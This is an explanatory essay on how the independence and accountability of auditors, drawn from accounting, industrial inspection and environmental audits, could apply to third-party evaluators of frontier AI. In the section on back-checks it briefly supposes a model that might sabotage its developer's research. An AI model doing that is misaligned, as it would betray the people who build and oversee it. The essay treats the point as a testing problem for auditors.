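Investors also seem to have trusted audited figures more. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) compared companies whose auditors came under inspection at different times. For the large American audit firms, they compared clients with foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. They measured how far share prices moved in the three days around an earnings announcement, relative to how surprising the earnings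 were. This response grew by almost 20% once inspections had begun.

Smaller auditors were brought under inspection over three years, which made it possible to compare American firms only with each other, and the response grew in that comparison too. These results reflect what investors believed and are not a direct test of whether the accounts became more accurate. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, although it did not fund the study.

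*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments barred inspection. Auditors open to inspection reported more material weaknesses and more often warned that a client might not survive. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began, so it is hard to explain the result by saying that the first group had always been better.

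How inspectors choose their cases can also affect auditors' effort. *The unintended consequences of the frequency of PCAOB inspection* (2016) links more frequent inspection to more rigorous decisions at small and midsize firms. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that teams at large firms could often predict which of their audits the firm would inspect, and concentrated their effort on those. After a favourable rating, effort fell back to its earlier level. A regulator of AI auditors could avoid this problem by inspecting every frontier audit, at least while there are only a few each year.

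### Whether a named partner does better work

Requiring a named person to sign the audit report costs much less than inspecting the audit. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied such a rule in the United Kingdom by comparing British companies before and after its introduction with matched American companies and with companies elsewhere in Europe. The results generally pointed to better audits, and fees rose significantly. According to the later study *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, they found that unusual accounting adjustments, a common sign that managers are manipulating profits, became smaller.

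The Netherlands had no tradition of personal signatures when it introduced a similar rule. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues detected no substantial change in audit quality there.

American audit partners still sign only their firm's name, but since January 2017 the firm has had to name the partner on a separate form. Supporters expected partners to feel more accountable and investors to use the names to judge a partner's record, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024). The accounting firms had resisted putting names in the audit report itself because they feared it would expose partners to lawsuits and push them into unnecessary procedures.

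Two studies of the American rule's first year reached different conclusions. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found a significant increase in audit quality. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) also found that several measures improved, but then compared the results with two groups of companies the rule had not affected. One group had already been naming its audit partners, and the other had received its audit reports just before the rule took effect. Relative to these groups, eight of nine measures of quality showed no statistically significant change.

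The second study has the better design, because simply comparing two years can make a general trend look like an effect of the rule. But it covers only the first few months, and American partners already faced inspections and lawsuits. A signature might have a larger effect in AI auditing, where auditors have fewer other reasons to worry, but we can't tell from the accounting studies.

### Bias that the auditor does not notice

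The threat of punishment can discourage an auditor from approving accounts she knows are wrong, but it gives her no reason to reject accounts she sincerely believes are right. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore think that auditors usually don't know when they are favouring a client. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an earlier paper by Bazerman and colleagues, argued that an auditor cannot be psychologically independent of a company that hires and pays her. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore later concluded that penalties are not the solution, according to a summary by the accounting professor James R. Martin. They also expected little from stricter accounting standards, because even slight ambiguity allows bias.

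Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the process by which conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their awareness. The theory would help explain why Andersen's staff could endanger the whole firm without anyone deciding that Enron was worth the risk.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on whom they work for. In the study, 139 auditors from a Big Four firm each read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). The company's auditors also gave valuations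 more favourable to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

An eight-point gap is modest, but the cases were hypothetical and no auditor had a real client to please. The participants also had unusual reasons to be careful, because they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen and had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. Real clients might therefore produce a larger bias. However, the experiment left out the review by colleagues and inspectors that real audits receive.

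A second experiment tested whether people could set their bias aside when they had a reason to. The 112 participants, who were not professional auditors, worked in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each side. The agents gave a public opinion on the company's value and had an incentive to favour their own side. They then gave the researchers a private estimate and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the experts' figure of $14 million. The private estimates were also biased, and the researchers infer that the agents believed their public opinions.

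Three dollars is a tiny incentive compared with the loss of a licence, but if the agents were unaware of their bias, a larger reward might not have helped them correct it. Because the agents began as open advocates, the experiment applies less directly to auditors who only audit than to an AI evaluator who first advises a developer on its safety case and later judges it.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the conditions under which having to answer to others reduces bias, makes no difference or increases it. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that the kind that helps is "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, respect the audience, and not know what it wants to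 hear. They must also be under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Accountability to the client fails this test because the auditor knows what the client wants. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman cite an earlier finding that auditors who feel accountable to the client are more likely to issue a favourable report than those who feel accountable to others in their own firm. Inspection by an outsider comes closer to passing, since auditors know in advance that it may happen. But firms can learn over the years what inspectors look for, and some auditors regard adverse findings as differences of professional judgment, which suggests limited respect for the inspectors.

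The unconscious-bias objection is therefore strong against fines but weaker against inspection. An auditor who expects a demanding stranger to ask for her reasons may look harder at inconvenient evidence, even if she doesn't suspect herself of bias. If she doesn't look harder, the inspector may still notice what she missed and require her firm to do the test properly next time. This may partly explain why audits improved after critical inspections even though the penalties were small.

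### What AI auditors answer to

AI auditing has few of these arrangements. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents it covered did not specify a role for the auditor. The review attributes this to the lack of enforceable standards. More than 66% of the audits were still concepts or proposals.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), is among the more developed arrangements. It applies to organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures through which a company controls its AI work. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, includes specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new. Accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against the standard, so a certifier that does poor work could lose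 its accreditation, though this would penalise the organisation rather than the individual auditor. The certificate also concerns how a company manages its AI, and a well-managed company can still build a dangerous model.

Several private bodies offer credentials to individuals. In 2025 ISACA, an association for information-technology auditors, introduced a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI, trains and tests auditors in using them. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors brings practitioners together to develop common standards and training. In September 2025 the British government announced plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI systems, as groundwork for professional certification or registration.

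Some AI auditors can already lose a credential. ISACA can withdraw its certificate from a holder who breaks its code of ethics, and a chartered accountant who does an AI audit badly can face discipline as an accountant. But losing a certificate stops someone from auditing AI only where a law or a customer requires the certificate. For frontier AI, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues treated a body with power over auditors' credentials as something policymakers still had to create.

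Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity. Specialists without accreditation could still do technical work, but a lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit. They suggest that the lead auditor should perhaps sign the findings, so that nobody can act as a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest. They say that signatures have been shown to improve financial audits, but the Dutch and American results don't support so strong a claim.

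A nonprofit overseer modelled on the PCAOB would inspect the auditors' work, with the power to fine them and revoke their accreditation. One suggested method is for the overseer to give a second auditor the same access and have it repeat the audit. This would show whether two competent auditors reach the same conclusion, which the overseer cannot learn from reading the first auditor's papers. It would also double the demand for scarce experts and for developers' time.

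Brundage and colleagues want several governments to have the power to appoint and remove the overseer's board members, so that no single government can capture the overseer. They also want diverse funding and substantial representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. The recent upheaval at the PCAOB makes involving several governments look prudent, although governments that disagree about AI may struggle to agree on a board.

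Civil liability is harder to transfer from accounting. An evaluator is usually much poorer than the developer it examines, and damages from one AI disaster could far exceed its fees. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to refuse the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. A developer might also sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice, but warn against leaving neither developer nor auditor liable for harm.

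An evaluator cannot lose more than it owns, so once a lawsuit would bankrupt it, higher damages add little deterrence, even though they increase L in the deterrence formula. For a small nonprofit, losing a credential that developers or the law required could be a stronger threat than a claim for billions of dollars that it could never pay.

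## Auditors structurally separated from the developer

Structural separation protects an auditor by removing the developer's means of applying pressure, rather than by giving the auditor a reason to resist it, as penalties do. Frontier developers still have many such means. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), they largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. An evaluator may be free of the developer in some of these respects and dependent on it in others, so readers need to know which ties remain even when an evaluator is described as "independent".

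### Eight ties between auditor and developer

*Ownership* is the most direct tie. Under full separation, the developer holds no stake in the audit organisation, and neither the organisation nor its staff hold a stake in the developer. Share options count as a stake because their value depends on the developer's share price.

*Revenue* covers everything of value that the auditor gets from the developer, including fees, grants and free computing power. An auditor that earns 60% of its income from one developer may have to close if it loses that client, while one that earns 5% can afford the loss.

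*Selection and dismissal* is the power to choose the auditor and to end its work. A developer can hold this power without paying the auditor, because outsiders usually need the developer's consent to get inside access. Kalkar and colleagues describe two common arrangements, one in which the developer opts in to outside testing and one in which it commissions and pays for the work. Payment can create a conflict of interest, but in their view the opt-in arrangement creates no incentive for independent evaluation and may still limit what the evaluator can report.

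*Control of scope and method* determines what an audit examines. If a developer limits an audit to a system's hacking skills, even an honest auditor will report nothing about biological weapons.

*Control of publication* is the power to block, delay or edit the report. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, lets developers point out confidential business information for redaction. It does not let them conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. This distinction will be hard to maintain when a developer considers the performance figure itself confidential.

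*Personnel* ties arise when people move between the developer and the auditor. An auditor who used to work for the developer may have to judge her own work, and one who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient. The hope of a job is harder to police because the auditor has nothing to declare until she applies.

*Social closeness* includes friendships, marriages and membership of the same small professional circle. No contract can remove it, and an organisation can have no formal ties to a developer while its staff socialise with the people they audit.

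*Premises and equipment* matter because evaluators often test a model on the developer's own servers. A developer that can read the test questions could train its next model to pass them. SecureBio forbids this by contract. It also withholds some tasks from all outside organisations and checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest, which would suggest that the other tasks had leaked. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods for this.

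### Degrees of separation among inspectors

Inspectors of industrial equipment such as pressure vessels and lifts have long worked under a standard that grades how separate they are from the maker. The 2012 edition of that standard, ISO/IEC 17020, sorted inspection bodies into three types, which the inspection software company Cenosco summarises. The right-hand column below applies these types to AI by analogy.

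| Type | Position of the inspection body | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | A third party that does not make, supply, own or use the items it inspects | A nonprofit evaluator that builds no frontier models |
| B | A separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation | A developer's internal testing team, kept apart from the product teams |
| C | Part of an organisation that also makes or uses such items, with safeguards to keep the duties apart | A consultancy that builds AI systems for some clients and audits them for others |

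The current edition, published in March 2026 (ISO, 2026), reduces these categories to "type A" and "type non-A" to make them less ambiguous. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, says in its guide *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* that inspection bodies have three years to adopt this edition, so the three older types will remain in use for some time.

The final draft of that edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment*, distinguishes independence from impartiality. A body's type reflects how independent it is, but both types have the same duty to be impartial, meaning objective about the outcome. Every inspection body must monitor relationships that could threaten its impartiality, including those based on ownership, management, personnel, shared resources, finances, contracts and marketing, and must eliminate or minimise any threat it finds. A type B unit can therefore do honest and useful work,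 but outsiders have less reason to assume that it does.

The draft allows some ties if the inspector takes responsibility for them. For example, an inspector may borrow the manufacturer's equipment, but the inspection body alone is responsible for the equipment's suitability and calibration. An AI evaluator would struggle to meet this condition because, when it tests a model on the developer's server, it usually cannot confirm that the model is the one the developer plans to release.

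Type A status would not be enough for a public AI audit. It mainly concerns the inspector's role and ownership. The draft forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences their results, but a type A body may still take its fee from the manufacturer. The draft also treats nearly everything the inspector learns as confidential unless the client agrees to release it or the law requires disclosure. An AI auditor could meet these rules while depending on the developer for all its income and having no right to publish its findings.

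An inspection body can also be type A for one activity and non-A for another. Similarly, an AI evaluator may be entirely separate from one developer and closely tied to its rival. Readers should therefore judge separation for each audit rather than once for each organisation.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluation that AI evaluators wrote themselves. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND (a research organisation) and AVERI (a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing).

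In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) summarise the standard's requirements. An evaluator needs enough technical access to at least ask the model open-ended questions and ideally examine its internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, enough time to be thorough, and "analytic autonomy", which is control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented.

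SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and has published an account of how it complies. It accepts no funding that depends on its results and lets no developer control its work financially or organisationally. Each public report states whether the developer paid. SecureBio chooses its own methods, interprets the evidence and writes the report. It also tells readers which versions of the model it tested, whether its access was too limited, and whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

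These rules are strict about scope, method and publication but looser about payment. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, so AEF-1 evidently allows an evaluator to take the developer's money if the amount doesn't depend on the findings. The developer also still chooses its evaluators, since even one with excellent rules needs the developer to grant access.

Adan and colleagues note that AEF-1 is also limited because it applies to a single evaluation and assumes the evaluator already has enough access for someone to assess. They also ask whether the evaluator could choose its next target without a provider's approval, test it harshly without risking its access, and keep going as new models appear. An evaluator might satisfy every clause of AEF-1 this year, publish a damaging report, and not be invited back next year.

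Researchers examined documents from 12 African evaluation projects carried out between 2022 and 2025. They distinguished authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the infrastructure it runs on, such as computing power, funding and access to models. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. Part of this result follows from the definitions, because the researchers count the ability to sustain testing as a component of independence. The distinction is still useful because evaluators who write every test may be unable to run any of them without a developer's goodwill.

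### Refusing the developer's money, or charging for the work

METR is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies and money given by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does accept free model access in the form of tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. It uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

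Adan and colleagues would count this as only partial control. They treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but a provider can usually withdraw free credits. If a developer stopped giving METR free tokens after a harsh report, METR could still pay its staff, but its research might slow down. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that such dependence pressures researchers to avoid findings that could endanger their access, even if nobody makes a threat.

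Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and says that it generally asks for the market value of its work. It presents this as the right approach until the field has matured and other ways of paying may be promising. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, as well as miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from the evaluation of that developer.

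Evaluators have good reasons to charge developers. Fees grow with the amount of work, while donations may not, and a field that relies on a few philanthropists may stay too small to examine every important model. A price also helps outsiders judge the relationship. If they learn that a developer paid $300,000 for six weeks of testing, they can compare that sum with the evaluator's budget, but they can't easily value an open-ended gift of tokens. A very low fee is itself a threat to independence under IESBA's code.

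The case against charging developers is that a paid evaluator has a reason to keep its clients. Apollo's ban on outcome-dependent fees stops a developer from paying more for a clean report, but the developer can still hire someone else next time. Experiments on auditors also suggest that working for a client can sway their judgment even when they don't risk losing that client.

Neither policy is stricter in every respect. METR's would rule out Apollo's ordinary income from developers, while Apollo's might rule out METR's free tokens, at least those used for general research, if they count as a grant. METR's policy seems safer for reports that the public must take largely on trust, because METR's salaries don't depend on any developer's next contract. But it works only while donors are generous, and it would be hard to extend to dozens of evaluators.

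AVERI has made a third choice, accepting donations from employees of leading AI companies. These donations were part of the $7.5 million it had raised by January 2026, The Decoder reported. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after leading policy research at OpenAI, defended these donors in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Many such employees own shares in the companies that an auditor would examine, though Brundage may well be right about them, and an employee's gift is not the same as her employer's. METR's rule avoids the need to guess at a donor's motives.

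### The pymetrics audit

The 2021 pymetrics audit shows how several ties to a developer can combine. Critics attacked it because the company funded it and company employees were co-authors, although the auditors were academics employed by their university and did not need the company's business to make a living.

The shared authorship is arguably worse than the payment. Readers can make some allowance for a fee, but when an auditor and the company it audits sign the same document, outsiders cannot tell whose judgment a sentence expresses. The company's engineers could have explained their system in a separate paper and let the auditors alone sign the findings.

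The scope was also narrow. The auditors checked whether the software met the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. They did not test whether the company's games identified people who would be good at the job. An employer who read "third-party audit" in the marketing could easily have assumed they had. Outside funding would not have prevented this misunderstanding, but letting the auditors set the scope might have.

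### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. That December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of the announcement. In January 2025, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch was holding back.

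Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and no evidence emerged that it broke this promise.

Epoch had built a test rather than conducted an audit, but it had three of the same ties to the developer. OpenAI paid Epoch, could see the test materials and could limit by contract what Epoch told the public. Epoch may still have been independent in fact, since the quality of a mathematics problem doesn't depend on who paid for it, but it no longer appeared independent. As a result, readers could no longer tell how much of the 25% score to credit to mathematical ability.

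When Epoch itself tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The difference from the first figure shows why outsiders want a separate body to run the test as well as write it. It does not show that the first figure was dishonest, because the model, the computing power and the set of problems all differed.

The secrecy did more damage than the funding. Good problems are expensive, and a developer is an obvious source of money. If Epoch had disclosed in November who its funder was and who could see the solutions, readers could have discounted the December result from the start.

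### A former employee who cannot sell her shares

Suppose an engineer leaves a developer to join an audit organisation. She knows the developer's systems better than anyone else on the audit team, and she owns $2 million of its shares. The developer is private, so she can sell only when it arranges a sale. If a critical report would cut the value of the shares by 5%, signing it would cost her $100,000.

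Disclosing her shares would warn readers but leave her incentive unchanged. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the assets, would not help either, because she would know it held the shares and the trustee couldn't sell them. Promising to sell at the first opportunity could make matters worse, since she would then care most about the price on that date. She could give the shares away irrevocably, but few people would give up $2 million to audit a former employer.

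Under Apollo's rule, an auditor who owns shares in a developer takes no part in evaluating that company. She could still audit its competitors, although a damaging report on a rival might raise the value of her shares. The developer may also have power over the shares, for instance by deciding who can take part in the next sale. In that case she faces intimidation as well as self-interest, which makes recusal look even more sensible.

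A two-year cooling-off period may weaken a former employee's friendships at the developer and make her less likely to audit her own code, but it would not remove her financial interest in the company if she still owns shares.

### Government institutes

A government institute has no shares in the developer and needs no fee from it, but politicians set its budget, appoint its leaders and decide what it should look for. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to a note on its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The international network of such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), it has "re-focused" on the science of evaluation, partly to support confident adoption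 of AI.

The risk is more that a government will steer an institute away from awkward subjects than that it will alter findings, and a new name is not evidence of altered findings. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* criticises American testing for concentrating on national security, and calls for research capacity that also covers subjects such as privacy and information integrity.

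Tech Policy Press argues that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is not independent of industry influence. The center tests models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Where such agreements are voluntary, a government tester, like a private one, needs the developer's consent to continue. A government may also buy the models its institute tests, which makes it a customer. Under ISO's definitions, an examination on a customer's behalf is a second-party audit.

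Joint testing by several countries could reduce the influence of any single government. The international network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. But Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each of its three published joint exercises also ran the models, so a report that names ten members doesn't represent ten separate tests. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record shows no case of Kenya running a model.

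Some private evaluators also receive public money. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. This does not tie METR to any developer, but it could matter if METR had to comment on how well those governments supervise AI.

### What separation costs in skill and access

The main objection to strict separation is that it excludes the people best able to do the audits. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), by the US government's NTIA, found that the supply of capable evaluators was lagging behind AI innovation. A permanent ban on auditing a former employer would bar Brundage from auditing OpenAI, for example, and would keep every other expert who leaves a developer from examining the systems they know best.

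The earlier worked example shows roughly how much skill is worth giving up for independence. An auditor finds 80% of faults but, because of mild conflicts of interest, reports only 70% of those she finds, or 56% of all faults. A fully separate replacement who reports 95% of what he finds must find at least 59% of faults to do as well. If strict rules leave only auditors who find half of the faults, the public is better off with the conflicted auditor.

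Separation may also reduce an auditor's access, because a developer is likely to show more to people it knows. But the law can require a developer to give access to an auditor it neither likes nor pays, just as it requires companies to show their records to tax inspectors.

Defenders of separation have several replies to the objection about skill. The easiest to carry out is disclosing auditors' ties to the developer. This keeps the expert on the team and lets readers decide how much to discount the findings. It would have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath. But readers seldom know how large the discount should be. Someone who learns that an auditor once worked for the developer could reasonably trust her findings a little less or a lot less.

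Cooling-off periods bar a developer's former employees from auditing it for a fixed time, but the length is hard to choose. Six months may be too short to weaken their loyalties, while after three years much of what they knew about its systems will be out of date.

Limiting the conflicted expert's role seems the most promising response. She can explain how a system works, suggest where to look and check the report for technical errors, while people without her conflict choose the tests and write the conclusions. Type C bodies in industrial inspection have a similar safeguard, keeping responsibility for inspection separate from their other work. The team must still include someone who can notice when the expert steers it away from a problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations pool scarce skills through subcontracting and consortia, which would make it easier to find a second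 specialist with different ties.

None of these measures addresses a conflict of interest that affects the whole organisation. If an evaluator gets most of its income from one developer, all of its staff share the conflict, and the evaluator can recuse itself only by turning down the work.

### Separate but careless

An auditor with no ties to the developer can still misunderstand the model, use a poor test or misread the results, and none of the eight kinds of separation makes these mistakes less likely. Developers sometimes use "independence" in a sense more relevant to such mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, says that outside assessments may add "methodological independence", meaning that a different approach could reveal errors in the developer's own. This requires the auditor to do more than repeat the developer's test, whether or not the developer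 pays for the audit.

Separating an auditor from the developer doesn't remove the auditor's other interests. An evaluator that relies on donors who fear AI may raise more money with alarming reports than with reassuring ones. A journalist may gain readers by exaggerating a fault. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry, and therefore don't want evaluators to decide for themselves which risks call for regulation. Unlike a bias in the developer's favor, a bias toward finding faults makes a clean report more convincing and a report of a fault less so.

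The rules evaluators have adopted are mostly promises they wrote themselves. SecureBio publishes corrections when it discovers errors and says it will keep a dated record of changes to its principles, so outsiders could notice if it relaxed them. But usually no regulator licenses or inspects evaluators, so none could penalise one that broke its own conflict-of-interest policy or confidently reported the results of a careless test. Critics could complain in public, and developers could stop inviting the evaluator, but developers might also stop inviting an evaluator because its work was too thorough.

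## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can depend on a client even when the fee is the same for a favorable report and a critical one, because the client decides whether to hire the auditor again. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects a critical report to cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Publishing that report would cost the auditor $300,000 in expected income next year. An auditor that takes no fee has a similar incentive if it hopes to test the developer's next model.

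Other professions limit financial dependence by capping the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. An evaluator would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, but there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher cap, but that would let evaluators depend more on each client. The alternative, which researchers tried in India, is to stop the audited company from choosing the auditor, paying it, or both.

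### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. On paper, auditors could lose certification for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

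*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

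| Change | How it worked | Type of reform |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor | Separation |
| Pooled pay | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | Separation |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later | Accountability |
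| Accuracy bonus (2010 only) | The fee became 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks | Accountability |

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate the old system's audits were. Auditors reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a major air pollutant, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, where a reading looks compliant without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

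The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since the auditors' readings still clustered below the limit more than the back-checks did. Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules in 2010, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than under the old ones.

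About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because they discharged less into the water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to 0.11.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over. More honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. An AI developer that faces no consequences for a critical audit has less reason to respond to it.

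### What the trial cannot separate

The trial's result is hard to interpret because it changed both sides of the earlier deterrence formula at once: the expected penalty and the value of the client's favour. Assignment and pooled pay made the client's favour worth less, because the plant could no longer rehire, dismiss or pay the auditor. Back-checks made detection more likely, and the bonus scheme added a definite loss of up to 17,500 rupees per audit for inaccurate auditors. The 80% reduction is therefore the effect of all these changes together, and Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one separately.

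In the first year, before the bonus began, auditors under the new rules already reported more pollution, so the other changes had an effect on their own. When the bonus began, their reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that rewarding accuracy helped further, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus, and the estimate depends on what they assume about the trend in pollution.

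There is also tentative evidence that inspection alone makes auditors report more accurately. After the colleges began back-checking plants that still chose and paid their auditors, audit firms reported more accurately at these plants if one of their clients had recently been back-checked.

The trial cannot show whether independent assignment and payment alone make auditors honest, because every auditor whom the researchers assigned and paid from the pool also faced back-checks. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract customers. If the fee were too low, even an honest auditor could not afford to take the readings.

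Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer's research. An overseer could still check whether the first evaluator ran the tests it described, but could not easily pay a bonus for the right answer.

### Choice without payment, and payment without choice

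Studies of existing markets are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but some isolate one part of the relationship between auditor and client. New York's vehicle emissions tests come close to isolating the effect of letting the client choose the auditor. The state fixes the test fee, which was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere during the period studied, and a station earns the same whether the car passes or fails. But drivers choose the station, and most stations also repair cars. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, with a typical gross margin of 50%, so a loyal customer could be worth far more than the test fee.

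*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, each extra rival led the station to pass about one more in every 100 cars that should have failed.

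The effect remained after the researchers controlled for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, which makes it less likely that stations in crowded areas were just seeing cleaner cars. It was absent at stations that tested only their owners' fleets and so had no customers to lose. It was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, for which the rules made a false pass easier to arrange.

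New York also held its stations accountable. In 2010 the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Even so, the threat of losing a licence did not stop customers who could go elsewhere from influencing the stations.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin found in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* that vehicle inspectors in Chile began misreporting as soon as they had a competitor. Giving each local market to a single inspector lowered approval rates and emissions without making the service worse.

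These findings suggest that having more AI evaluators may not improve audits as much as many people hope. A larger pool would bring in more skill, which is why Brundage and colleagues want one, but it would also give developers more chances to find a lenient evaluator if they do the choosing. Expanding the pool is safer if someone else chooses the evaluator.

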